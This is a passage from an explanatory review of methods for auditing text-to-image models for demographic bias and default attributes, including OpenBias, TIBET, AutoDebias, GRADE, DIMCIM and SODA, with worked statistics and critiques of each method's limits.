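If 30 of 50 female nurses and 20 of 50 male nurses wore pink, a standard chi-squared test would give a p-value of about 0.046, which would count as an association at the 5% level if this were the only pair tested. Among 190 pairs, the procedure would report the association only if at least 173 of them had p-values that small. It would easily report the complete split between pink and blue, which has a p-value below 10⁻²². The correction therefore mainly makes the auditor miss weak associations, some of which can be recovered by generating more images.

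Associations among more than two attributes are harder to detect. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, in a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women or white men. An image model could do the same with clothing, by drawing Black men and white women in pink and everyone else in blue. A check of every pair of attributes would find no association, because colour would be independent of both gender and race, even though the two together determine it.

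The number of attribute combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups. Jung and colleagues describe a case in which 27 attributes produce more than seven billion groups, so a full audit would need about as many samples as there are people.

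Each group also gets fewer observations. One set of simulations in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) divides 1,000 observations among 26 groups, which leaves about 38 in each. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error for a share near one half would be about 16 percentage points. Auditors of image models can generate more images, whereas auditors of decisions about real people usually have a limited set of records. But generating more images helps much less with combinations that the model almost never produces.

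An auditor who lists 20 attributes measures only those 20, so even unlimited images won't reveal an association with a twenty-first. Adding attributes to the list reduces the number of associations the audit can miss, but someone still has to think of each attribute.

### Should gender, race and age come first?

Auditors cannot measure every attribute, and they have good reasons to begin with demographic ones. Demographic bias can do much more harm than a default such as always drawing round cookies. Girrbach and colleagues note that US federal law protects people against discrimination by gender and race. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which more than 80% of the inmates drawn by Stable Diffusion had dark skin, although people of colour made up less than half of the US prison population. They warn that if police used such a model to sketch suspects, the bias could contribute to false convictions.

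There is a good argument for measuring gender and race first, but the result does not cover all harmful bias, because some harmful stereotypes link a group to something that is not demographic. Jung and colleagues tested how three older versions of Stable Diffusion depict disability. Compared with US health statistics, all three drew too many wheelchair users and too few people with other disabilities. A count of gender, race and age would have missed this, because it has no label for a wheelchair.

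The usual lists can also be too short for discrimination law. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that Hungarian Roma face discrimination in housing and French people of Maghrebi descent in employment. The four races in the audit by Luo and colleagues include neither group. Smith and colleagues found in their survey of automated audits that auditors rarely examine combinations beyond gender and race. A short list is reasonable when resources are limited, as long as the auditor names the attributes whenever they report the score.

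### Is any audit really open?

One could object that open-set audits have the same problem, since every measurement needs categories. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), describes a method meant to measure bias "without any preconceived notions". It uses a captioning model to describe each image, extracts the objects from the captions, merges synonyms and removes words it treats as irrelevant. For one version of Stable Diffusion, "man" appeared 1,326 times and "woman" 940 times, although the prompts did not specify gender. Nobody had to list those two words in advance, but the method cannot count anything the captioning model omits or the filter removes.

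Audits that use a language model to propose attributes have similar gaps. *MineTheGap* (2025) reports that *OpenBias* proposed only 19 distinct biases across 200 prompts, and *AutoDebias* reports that *OpenBias* had no category for "spiky hair" or "sleeve tattoo". Both findings come from developers of competing methods, who chose the tests, so they are better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are.

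*SCALEX* avoids labelling images for much of its analysis by comparing the image model's internal activity for different prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a female doctor". But the prompts still have to come from a person, a language model or a collection of captions. The objection that openness is a matter of degree is therefore correct, and the argument about labels applies to any audit that reduces images to a set of categories.

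With the nine values Luo and colleagues used, an auditor cannot record a firefighter's red suit, whereas a caption can mention one that nobody expected. Auditors who use a fixed list can also publish their images, as Balestri did, so that anyone who later suspects an association with clothing can label the same 3,200 images again.

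## OpenBias: letting a language model propose the biases

In *OpenBias*, a language model reads ordinary captions and proposes attributes to check, such as train colour or laptop brand, so the auditor doesn't have to think of them. D'Incà and colleagues used it in 2024 to audit Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL, in the first large open-set audit of text-to-image models.

### From captions to images

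The captions came from COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs that people had described in a sentence. From COCO, D'Incà and colleagues kept about 123,000 captions that mention a single person, because they considered bias about people the most sensitive kind. They did not filter Flickr30k this way, and its captions led to more attributes of objects.

The language model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For example, given "A picture of a doctor", it proposed the bias "person gender", with the classes (permitted values) "male" and "female" and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?" It also proposed "person age", with the classes "young", "middle-aged" and "old".

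The instructions to Llama 2 included worked examples, such as the doctor example. The researchers used examples that Llama 2 had produced itself, because the model might have repeated the classes from human-written examples for every caption. According to *OpenBias*, this ensures that the examples introduce no human bias. But Llama 2 learned from human writing, and the doctor example covers only gender and age, so it may have steered the model towards the attributes that closed-set audits already measure.

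Llama 2 proposed biases for each caption separately, so the combined list contained many near-duplicates. D'Incà and colleagues merged biases that shared at least 75% of their classes and dropped any that had fewer than 30 captions. For COCO, more than 90 entries remained, including frisbee colour, toothbrush type and wave size. The merging was incomplete, since "horse breed", "horse color" and "skiing location" each appear twice. The 30-caption minimum removes attributes that matter only in unusual scenes, even if the default in those scenes is strong.

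OpenBias filtered out captions that already answer the question. Llama 2 first judged each caption, then a second check searched it for the classes and their synonyms in ConceptNet, a public database of how words relate. For example, "A man riding an elephant" should be dropped from the test for gender but kept in the test for race.

For each remaining attribute, the researchers picked 100 captions at random and generated ten images per caption. The VQA model LLaVA-1.5-13B labelled the 1,000 images, with "unknown" as an extra option.

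D'Incà and colleagues left the "unknown" answers out of their statistics, which can make a model look more biased. If LLaVA cannot identify the breed in eight of ten pictures of a horse and gives the same answer for the other two, the severity is 1, the maximum, based on only two images. In the audit by Jaiswal and colleagues, by contrast, surgeons whose gender the software could not identify made a model look less biased.

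### Context-aware and context-free scores

OpenBias calculates the entropy-based severity score in two ways. The context-aware score uses only the images from one caption. The context-free score uses the average share of each class across all the captions for an attribute.

The two scores can differ because a caption can influence an attribute without mentioning it. Neither "A person is running" nor "A military is running" specifies gender, but a model may draw many more men for the second.

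In Stable Diffusion XL, motorcycle type scored much higher on the context-aware measure than on the context-free one. The model tended to draw one type of motorcycle for a given caption, but the type varied between captions. Bed type scored high on both measures because the model usually drew a double bed, whatever the caption.

The two scores can be far apart. Suppose a model draws only scooters for one caption, only cruisers for another, only racing bikes for a third and only dirt bikes for a fourth. With these four classes, each caption has a severity of 1, but the mix averaged across captions is even and has a severity of 0. If the model drew only scooters for all four captions, both scores would be 1.

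A small gap between the scores is weak evidence that the caption matters, because some gap is unavoidable. Averaging can only make a mix more even, so the mean context-aware score can never be lower than the context-free score. Small samples widen the gap, because ten images rarely divide evenly among the classes. If a model drew five types of motorcycle with equal probability for every caption, the context-aware score would average about 0.15, while the context-free score for 1,000 images would be close to 0.

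### Yellow trains, Apple laptops and a dirt road

D'Incà and colleagues illustrate their findings with images from individual captions. These examples come from Stable Diffusion XL:

| Attribute | Caption | What the model tended to draw |
|---|---|---|
| Train colour | "A train zips down the railway in the sun" | Yellow trains |
| Laptop brand | "A photo of a person on a laptop in a coffee shop" | Laptops with an Apple logo |
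| Horse breed | "A cop riding a horse through a city neighborhood" | Quarter horses, an American breed |
| Clothing | "The lady is sitting on the bench holding her handbag" | Formal clothes |
| Child's race | "Small child hurrying toward a bus on a dirt road" | Black children |
| Gender | "A traffic officer leaning on a no turn sign" | Only men |

An audit limited to gender, race and age could have found only the last two of the six patterns, and only if it had used those captions. But each row is based on images from a single caption, so the table does not show that Stable Diffusion XL generates mostly yellow trains or mostly Apple laptops.

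The older versions sometimes had different defaults. For the dirt-road caption, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 consistently drew children with lighter skin, and for the woman on the bench they drew more casual clothes. All three versions drew more boys than girls for "Toddler in a baseball cap on a wooden bench". Overall, the biases were slightly more severe in XL than in the older versions.

The dirt-road images are the most worrying result. D'Incà and colleagues interpret them as showing a harmful link between Black children and poverty. This is plausible, but the caption also mentions a bus and a child in a hurry, and either could have affected the result. Replacing only "dirt road" with "paved street" would be a better test. The researchers acknowledge that they studied the role of context only qualitatively.

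*GradBias*, a follow-up by the same researchers, partly addresses this by estimating which word in a prompt most affects an attribute. It calculates how sensitive the VQA model's answer is to small changes in the numerical representation of each word. For "A passenger train on a track next to a station", it identified "passenger" as the word that most influenced the train's colour.

D'Incà and colleagues checked such results by removing the words of 391 captions one at a time and generating new images after each removal. *GradBias* correctly identified the most influential word in 44% to 49% of cases, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. Random guessing was right in 36% to 38% of cases, so the method's explanation for any single caption is not very reliable.

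Equal shares are also an odd standard for many of these attributes, since horse breeds, for example, are not equally common. One alternative is to compare generated images with the model's training photographs, which separates imbalance already in the data from imbalance the model added. *OpenBias* does this for StyleGAN3, a model that generates faces without a prompt. Race, smiling, hair length and nose piercings were more uneven in the generated images than in the training photographs, while gender and hair colour were about as uneven in both.

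### How reliable are the labels?

D'Incà and colleagues tested 11 VQA models on images from Stable Diffusion XL and chose LLaVA-1.5-13B as the best overall. They compared the models' answers with labels from FairFace, a classifier that labels the gender, age and race of faces. The table shows how often LLaVA agreed with FairFace.

| Captions | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 92.8% | 72.3% | 55.9% |
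| Flickr30k | 90.9% | 74.8% | 58.3% |

Two labellers can disagree about many individual images and still report similar overall shares if their disagreements cancel out. For gender and age, the disagreements largely cancelled out. For race, the KL divergence between the two sets of shares (0 when they are identical) was about six times as large for Stable Diffusion XL images as for real photographs. The dirt road finding therefore concerns race, the attribute on which LLaVA's labels are least reliable.

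FairFace can also be wrong. In another test, the researchers grouped photographs of 827 people by the gender and ethnicity those people had stated, then labelled each generated face according to the group whose average it most resembled. LLaVA agreed with these labels in 98% of cases for gender and 78% for race. It agreed with FairFace less often, but this test still compares one automatic labeller with another.

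A comparison with earlier results for 36 professions was less reassuring. It used a scale from 0 (equal numbers of men and women) to 1 (only one gender). *OpenBias* and the earlier work reported similar scores for nurses (0.94 and 0.99) but very different ones for doctors (0.23 and 0.78) and cooks (0.00 and 0.82). D'Incà and colleagues describe the average difference of 0.20 as high alignment, which is generous, since an auditor relying on the OpenBias scores would conclude that the model has no gender default for cooks. D'Incà's team used four prompt wordings of its own for each profession, so the prompts may explain some of the difference.

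None of these tests covers trains, laptops or horses. The main evidence for attributes of objects is a study in which 55 people gave 2,200 answers about 15 attributes. Each question showed ten images from one caption. The participants chose the most common class and rated the strength of the bias from 0 to 10, or answered "No bias".

The participants' average ratings differed from the OpenBias scores by a mean of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two were particularly close for train colour, vehicle type and people's age, gender and emotion. But the participants and OpenBias agreed on the most common class in only 67% of cases. D'Incà and colleagues note that bias is subjective. This may explain differences in the ratings, but it explains less well why they disagreed on the most common class, since choosing the most common colour among ten trains, for example, is mostly counting.

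The participants judged only attributes that OpenBias had already proposed, so their answers cannot show how many it missed.

### TIBET and its counterfactual prompts

*TIBET*, which first appeared in December 2023, audits one prompt at a time and includes a test of what the language model leaves out. GPT-3.5 proposes attributes for the prompt, then writes counterfactual prompts, each a copy of the original with one thing changed. For "A nurse in a hospital", GPT-3.5 proposed gender, race, age, stereotypical attire and setting. A counterfactual prompt for gender might be "A male nurse in a hospital".

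The image model generates 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual. A VQA model describes them in words, and the auditor compares how often each word appears in the two sets:

similarity = sum of the smaller frequency of each word / sum of the larger frequency of each word

Suppose 80% of the original images show a woman and 20% show a man, all the images for "a female nurse" show women, and all those for "a male nurse" show men. If "woman" and "man" were the only words, the similarity to the female set would be (0.8 + 0) / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.67. The similarity to the male set would be (0 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 1), or about 0.11. The original images are much closer to the female set, which indicates a bias towards women.

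The bias score measures how unequal these similarities are. It is the square root of the ratio of their mean absolute deviation to the largest possible deviation. In this example, the two similarities each lie about 0.28 from their mean. The largest possible deviation for two values is 0.5, so the score is √(0.28 / 0.5), or about 0.75. With equal numbers of women and men, the score would be 0.

For "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 had its highest scores for culture, gender and facial expression, and the VQA model mostly described the people as Greek. When the prompt specified a Native American philosopher, only "man" and "serious" remained among the five most common words.

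Counterfactual prompts can also reveal associations. Compared with images for the neutral prompt, the ratio of men to women was higher for pharmacists in Asia and Africa and lower for pharmacists in Europe. An auditor could likewise change the road in the dirt-road caption and check whether the children's race changes too.

The method works only if the image model follows the changed prompt, and Luo and colleagues found that this does not always happen with mixed couples. The VQA model in *TIBET* also missed about 18% of the details that people saw in the images. In simulations, errors at that rate changed the bias score by about 13%.

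To test the proposed attributes, the researchers showed people 100 prompts, each with ten attributes. Some were GPT-3.5's proposals for that prompt, and the rest were sampled at random. The participants judged whether each attribute could lead to bias. They agreed with 90% of GPT-3.5's proposals, but GPT-3.5 had proposed only 54% of the attributes they considered relevant. For common societal biases such as gender, it had proposed 87% of them.

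The language model was therefore much better at predicting familiar social biases than at predicting other defaults, which closed-set audits are most likely to miss. Even the 54% does not measure how many of the images' biases GPT-3.5 predicted, because the participants saw only the prompts, to match what GPT-3.5 had worked from.

### Details that the caption does not suggest

*AutoDebias* argues that open-set methods such as OpenBias are "still bounded by the given pre-defined sets" and miss small visual details such as red glasses or blue hair. Its own detector starts from the images, giving a few to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can interpret pictures, and asking which attributes appear unusually often.

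The two methods were compared on 17 biases that the researchers had implanted in image models. They trained a model on altered examples so that certain word combinations would trigger a detail the prompt did not request. A prompt containing "president" and "writing", for instance, produced a bald man with a red tie. Other implanted details included spiky hair and a sleeve tattoo.

With ten images, AutoDebias detected 91.6% of the biases on average, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. OpenBias has no scores for hairstyles, facial features or accessories, so its average covers only headwear and general biases such as gender and race. In those two categories, AutoDebias detected 96% and 99% of the biases.

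This is a harsh test for a method that works from captions, because the details were deliberately arbitrary. A caption about a president writing doesn't suggest a sleeve tattoo. Ordinary defaults, such as a white coat on a doctor, are easier to guess. The scoring also favoured AutoDebias, which could count its best result from several overlapping groups of images. But the test shows that OpenBias can miss a default that appears in nearly every image if the language model generates no question about it.

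OpenBias can also propose biases that don't apply to the images. *MineTheGap* describes a caption about a person holding a hot dog, for which OpenBias generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity, although the images showed no person.

Longer lists also produce more false alarms, and OpenBias ranks attributes without testing whether chance could explain their scores. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured this problem in methods that use a language model to look for patterns in a model's output. Their tasks included finding when an image model favours cats of a certain colour or right-handed people. Across two text tasks and three image tasks, between 40% and nearly 100% of the patterns these methods reported were false. They did not test OpenBias, whose 1,000 images per attribute make chance a less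 likely explanation for a high context-free score.

DISCO, the remedy from Madras and colleagues, tests each hypothesis on new output and aims to keep the share of discoveries that are false below a chosen limit, such as 10%. In one version, the language model receives a rough measure of the strength of the evidence for its earlier hypotheses, but not the output itself. It can use that feedback to choose what to test next, which Llama 2 could not do in OpenBias.

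The "Open" in OpenBias means that the list of attributes depends on the captions. The list is much longer than Luo and colleagues' list of sex, age and race, and it includes attributes that few auditors would think to check. But Llama 2 writes it before Stable Diffusion generates any images. If every generated nurse wore a yellow hat, OpenBias could not report it unless Llama 2 had already proposed a question about hats.

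## GRADE: the default shapes, colours and states of everyday things

Rassin and colleagues built GRADE to measure how varied a model's images are, whether or not they show people. As in *OpenBias*, a language model writes the questions before any images exist. But GRADE starts from a list of 100 common concepts, such as cookies, umbrellas, suitcases and bears, and its questions cover the attributes that tend to vary in each. Examples include the shape of a teapot and whether a cake is whole or partly eaten.

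### From a bakery to a volcano crater

For each concept, GPT-4o wrote three common prompts, such as "a cookie during Christmas festivities", and three uncommon ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". If the cookies are still round in the volcano, their shape probably comes from the word "cookie" and not from the scene. To check that the common prompts were in fact more common, Rassin and colleagues counted how often the nouns in each prompt occur together in LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. The average was 30,655 times for common prompts and 956 for uncommon ones.

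GPT-4o also wrote about four questions per concept, 405 in total, each with a list of possible answers. For example, "Does the cake have multiple tiers?" has two possible answers, and "What species of bear is depicted in the image?" has six. Twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 then generated 100 images for each prompt, or 720,000 in all. GPT-4o answered the questions about each image and matched its answers to the lists. If nothing matched, it chose "none of the above", and the image did not count towards that question's score. In a sample of 1,000 answers, 115 were "none of the above". The image did not show the requested object in 92 of those, and the right answer was missing from the list in only three.

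The score for each question is the normalised entropy of the answers. Rassin and colleagues calculated it for each prompt and for all six prompts together. A model that drew only star-shaped cookies for Christmas prompts and only round ones for the others would score 0 on each prompt but above 0 on the six combined.

A longer answer list lowers the score, just as it raises severity. The list for the material of a bin has 16 entries, so a model that made half its bins plastic and half steel would score 1 / log₂ 16, or 0.25. Overlapping entries can raise the score. The list of materials includes "metal", "steel" and "stainless steel", so identical bins could count as varied if GPT-4o described them differently. Rassin and colleagues say they checked the lists for synonyms, but their published list of bin shapes contains both "round" and "circular".

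### Male detectives and analogue clocks

GRADE counts a value as a default when it appears in at least 80% of the images. The last column of the table gives the share of the 405 questions that have a default when all six prompts are combined.

| Model | Score, six prompts combined | Score, single prompts | Questions with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.64 | 0.49 | 39% |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.62 | 0.47 | 39% |
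| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.61 | 0.46 | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 39% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 40% |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 | 44% |
| LCM-SDXL | 0.58 | 0.45 | 44% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.52 | 0.36 | 50% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.48 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 56% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 | 56% |

Between 76% and 90% of the concepts had at least one default, depending on the model. SDXL made 99.6% of its detectives male. Every tie from Stable Diffusion 3 was a necktie, not a bow tie, and every clock from FLUX.1-schnell was analogue. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 for "a princess at a children's party" and consistently showed a white princess in a dress and tiara.

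The scores for individual questions cluster near 0 and near 1, so an average of 0.47 doesn't mean that a model is moderately varied in everything. FLUX.1-dev generated a patterned rug in every image of "a rug at a palace" (0). Its cars in a dealership had fairly varied colours (0.78), and the location of its neon signs at a diner was almost evenly split (0.99).

An answer can also count as a default without producing a low score. An 80–20 split on a yes-or-no question counts as a default but scores 0.72, higher than any model's average.

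### Do larger models vary less?

Across the 12 models, Rassin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.7 between size and diversity, so larger models tended to produce less varied images. They caution that 12 models are few, that the models also differ in training data and architecture, and that the result does not show size is the cause. Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion parameters, and FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion, both score 0.47, which is another reason for doubt.

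Models whose images were more often labelled "none of the above" also had higher diversity (r = 0.8). The label usually meant that the model had left out the requested object. Training a model to follow prompts more closely may therefore make its images less varied.

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, measures both sides of this possible trade-off by testing whether a model varies an attribute by default and whether it can produce a particular value on request. It covers 30 everyday objects and excludes people by design. It has 930 "coarse" prompts, such as "A table in a living room", and 14,641 "dense" prompts that add one attribute, such as "A metal dining table in a living room".

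A VQA model estimates the probability that each image shows, for example, a metal table. The score for "metal" is its average probability minus the average for the other materials. If the averages for a coarse prompt are 0.9 for wood, 0.2 for glass and 0.1 for metal, the scores are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The mean of their absolute values is 0.5. The "Does-It" metric is 1 minus that mean, which is also 0.5 here. A higher value means a more even mix. The "Can-It" metric is the average score of the requested value in images from dense prompts.

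| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (proprietary) | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The two larger models were less varied by default and better at following instructions, as the trade-off predicts. But the table covers only four models, and their Does-It scores span just 0.03. Teotia and colleagues found a bigger difference within Flow-Int alone when they raised the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, from 2.0 to 7.5. The Does-It score fell from 0.839 to 0.802, and the Can-It score rose from 0.261 to 0.315. Rassin and colleagues ran every model with its default software settings, so differences in guidance may have contributed to the GRADE ranking.

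Models could draw alternatives to most of the defaults in *DIMCIM*. All four mostly drew passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds, but some could draw military planes, glass tables and flying birds on request. However, all four put pillows and blankets on beds even when the prompt asked for a bed without them, and most confused "open" with "closed", although they drew both when the prompt mentioned neither.

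Defaults can also change when developers make a model faster. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast models with the slower ones they are meant to replace, using 48 objects and 11 colours. It measured the total variation distance, which is the share of a fast model's images that would have to change colour to match the slower model's mix of colours. Once the difference expected from chance was subtracted, the distances ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. For SDXL Turbo the distance was 0.254, or about a quarter of the images.

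SDXL Turbo produced fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones than SDXL, while a fast version of FLUX shifted the other way. When Yin and colleagues named a colour in the prompt, the difference shrank by 74% to 90% in the five fast models they tested this way.

The GRADE score can miss such a shift because entropy does not show which value is most common. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons by Yin and colleagues, entropy changed by at most 0.05 even though the distance, before correcting for chance, was at least 0.30.

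Newer models are not always less varied. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), people compared sets of images from five models, and they did not rate any of the other three significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1, two of the newer models. The raters, like GRADE's labeller, needed a specific question. In a trial with sets of four images, they gave the expected answer 30% of the time when asked only which set was more diverse, and 82.5% of the time when told which attribute to judge.

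### Why captions omit the colour of a banana

Rassin and colleagues trace defaults to the captions in the training data. People rarely write "yellow" before "banana", because readers assume the colour. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call this reporting bias, "the tendency of people to not state the obvious".

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain reporting bias with philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, one of which is to give no more information than the listener needs. They note that "yellow banana" is a less likely word pair than "green banana". *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) reports the same bias in image captions, based on a search of 2.33 billion English LAION captions for colour words directly before nouns.

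This habit can make a default stronger than the imbalance in the photographs. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of bananas, 80 yellow and 20 green, and the captions mention the colour of 15 green ones and five yellow ones. The other 80 photographs are captioned simply "banana", and 75 of them, or 94%, show yellow bananas. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would draw yellow bananas 94% of the time for "a banana", although they make up only 80% of the collection.

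A model trained only on text has the opposite problem. Paik and colleagues found that the colours language models associate with objects matched the distorted frequencies with which text mentions those colours more closely than they matched human perception. An image model is also trained on photographs, so it learns that bananas are yellow, but it may learn this too rigidly.

Rassin and colleagues tested their explanation on Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, all trained on LAION. For 50 combinations of a concept and an attribute, they collected up to 150 captions that mentioned the concept without stating or implying the attribute. For example, they excluded "a classic chocolate chip cookie" because it implies a round cookie. They generated 20 images from each caption and compared them with the original photographs.

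The frequencies were similar, with a correlation of 0.73 to 0.88, depending on the model, and a total variation distance of 0.10 to 0.13. The images were about as diverse as the photographs, with an average entropy of 0.62 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 or 0.65 for the photographs. For GRADE's own prompts, which did not come from LAION, the correlation was lower, at 0.61 to 0.72.

These models evidently reproduce much of the mix in photographs whose captions omit the attribute. Rassin and colleagues did not compare these photographs with ones whose captions mention the attribute, so it is less clear that the omission narrowed the mix. The photographs may have been unbalanced whatever their captions said. Comparing the models with the photographs also cannot explain why newer models are less varied, since the three models compared are among the most varied in the audit.

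Teotia and colleagues compared a version of Flow-Int with its training photographs, regardless of what the captions mentioned, and found a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that imbalance in the photographs alone explains much of the result. But flying birds were fairly common in the photographs and rare in the generated images. Reporting bias could explain this exception if people write "a bird in flight" when a bird is flying and "a bird" when it is perched. Teotia and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they warn that adding photographs of an attribute may not be enough to make a model draw it by default.

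Collecting more captions of the same kind is also unlikely to remove reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues found that captions in very large collections rarely mention counts, spatial relations, negations or the order of events, and that captions written by language models omit them too. Annotators given more specific instructions mentioned counts and spatial relations two to three times as often. The researchers studied models that interpret images, and they set colour aside as an easier case because a model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to horses. This may be why text-to-image models can usually produce an unusual colour on request even when they have a strong default.

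### The same picture for unrelated prompts

Images can also be repetitive because the model does not recognise a word in the prompt. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi et al., 2026) examines "default images", which are nearly identical pictures that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, produces for unrelated prompts.

The researchers wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They found ten recurring pictures among the 520 resulting images, such as a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. They had used the same seed throughout, which probably made the images more alike. When they changed the seed, the same prompt produced different default images that shared only some motifs.

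Simonen and colleagues looked for default images in ordinary use by analysing 757,728 images that users had generated from prompts of up to 25 characters. They grouped images that CLIP rated as very similar and kept only the groups whose prompts differed in wording and meaning. This left 4,715 groups, which contained 4.84% of the images. They say this figure does not measure how common default images are on Midjourney, because it depends on their choice of prompts and thresholds. None of the ten pictures from the first experiment reappeared.

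Simonen and colleagues attribute default images to gaps in the training data, although they had no access to that data or to the model. Their tests with longer prompts fit this explanation, because the images followed the familiar words in those prompts and the default images disappeared. The tendency to draw cookies as round needs a different explanation, since "cookie" is already a familiar word.

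### How a model settles what the prompt leaves open

Two studies from 2026 examined the internal activity of image models as they filled in missing details. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled attributes such as gender, and trained simple classifiers to predict each label from the activity of a single layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the predictions were generally more accurate for self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information, than for cross-attention layers, where the prompt text enters.

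A layer can contain information about a choice without influencing it, so Zaleska and colleagues also altered the activity of two to four self-attention layers. This reduced the imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087 for gender and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race, where 0 means the images match the reference distribution. These layers can therefore change the outcome, although other parts of the model may also contribute.

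Yamamoto and colleagues studied when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium makes these choices. They had a language model answer questions about unfinished images using the image model's internal activity. Its answers were more accurate than those of a VQA model that looked at the blurred, half-finished picture, so the internal activity contained details that were not yet easy to see. Accuracy for colour and material rose most between steps 6 and 13 of 28, and accuracy for the number of objects rose most between steps 13 and 21.

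This suggests that a cookie's default colour usually emerges after its position in the picture. But low accuracy at step 6 could also mean that the colour was already settled and the language model could not detect it. Neither study traces a default to particular training captions, so the link between reporting bias and how these defaults form inside the model is untested.

### When a default matters

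Some defaults are useful. Most people who ask for a mirror expect a frame, and most who ask for a cake expect a whole one. If a model produced half-eaten cakes as often as whole ones, its GRADE score would improve, but most users would be annoyed. Such a default does little harm if it matches what people usually mean and they can easily override it.

A default becomes a loss of variety when users would have welcomed other possibilities. Someone looking for ideas for a biscuit tin may not think to ask for a star-shaped cookie if every example is round. Asking does not always work either, as with the beds that had unwanted pillows. Loss of variety also matters when developers use generated images to train other systems. Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures from fast models. When they selected pictures whose colours matched those of the slower model, accuracy rose by 4.3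 percentage points overall, and by 7.5 points for the group on which the classifier did worst.

Default images also serve some users worse than others. Finnish and Tagalog speakers may get an irrelevant portrait when they type their ordinary word for a horse or a forest. In a survey of 48 people by Simonen and colleagues, average satisfaction was 2.4 out of 7 for a default image and 4.6 for an image that matched its prompt.

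Other defaults carry a social stereotype. SDXL's male detectives fit a familiar belief about who does that job, and FLUX.1-dev's white princesses leave out most of the world's children. Zaleska and colleagues point out that the same process gives flowers a default colour and makes professionals male by default, so an auditor cannot identify a harmful default from the mechanism alone. Recent models still have such defaults. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and two other models all averaged above 3 on a bias scale from 0 to 5.

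Many cases fall between these types. One is the tall, white, tiered wedding cake, which Kasaei and Rohban describe as "one cultural template". A couple whose tradition has a different cake, or none, might reasonably see the default as a judgement about what counts as a wedding.

GRADE can detect defaults of all these kinds, but its overall score gives them equal weight. The detective's gender and the type of clock are each one question among 405. A developer could raise the score by varying clocks and bricks while every detective remained a man. The individual results are therefore more informative than the average, provided the reader knows the social context.

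GRADE also scores each attribute separately, so it cannot detect an association like the one between the nurses' gender and the colour of their uniforms. Rassin and colleagues leave relationships between attributes to future work.

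## Two audits of what images attach to gender, age and ethnicity

Two audits from 2025 keep the familiar demographic categories but measure what is associated with them. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues name a group in the prompt and check how a product such as a car changes. Girrbach and colleagues name a job, activity, place or object and count the men and women in the images.

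### Comparing a plain car with a car "for women"

Choi and colleagues' method, SODA (Stereotyped Object Diagnostic Audit), uses pictures of products without people. The neutral prompt for a car is "car, one product only, no people", and a cued prompt adds a group, as in "car for women, one product only, no people".

The 2025 version covers cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears. The groups are young adults, middle-aged and elderly people, men, women, and White, Black and Asian people. GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and the SDXL version of Stable Diffusion each generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 2,700. A June 2026 revision added sofas, clocks and toasters, the group "Latinx", and two models, FLUX.2 Pro and Qwen Image, for a total of 8,000 images.

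Choi and colleagues used four attributes for every product: its colour, the background colour, whether text appears on the product, and whether text appears in the background. To find four more for each pairing of model and product, they showed GPT-4o 18 sample images and asked which features could distinguish the groups. For GPT Image-1's cars, the four were body type, headlights, wheels and background lighting.

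SODA is therefore more open-ended than *OpenBias*, whose language model writes its questions before any images are generated. But GPT-4o looked specifically for differences between groups, and the results also include the sample images, which may slightly exaggerate those differences.

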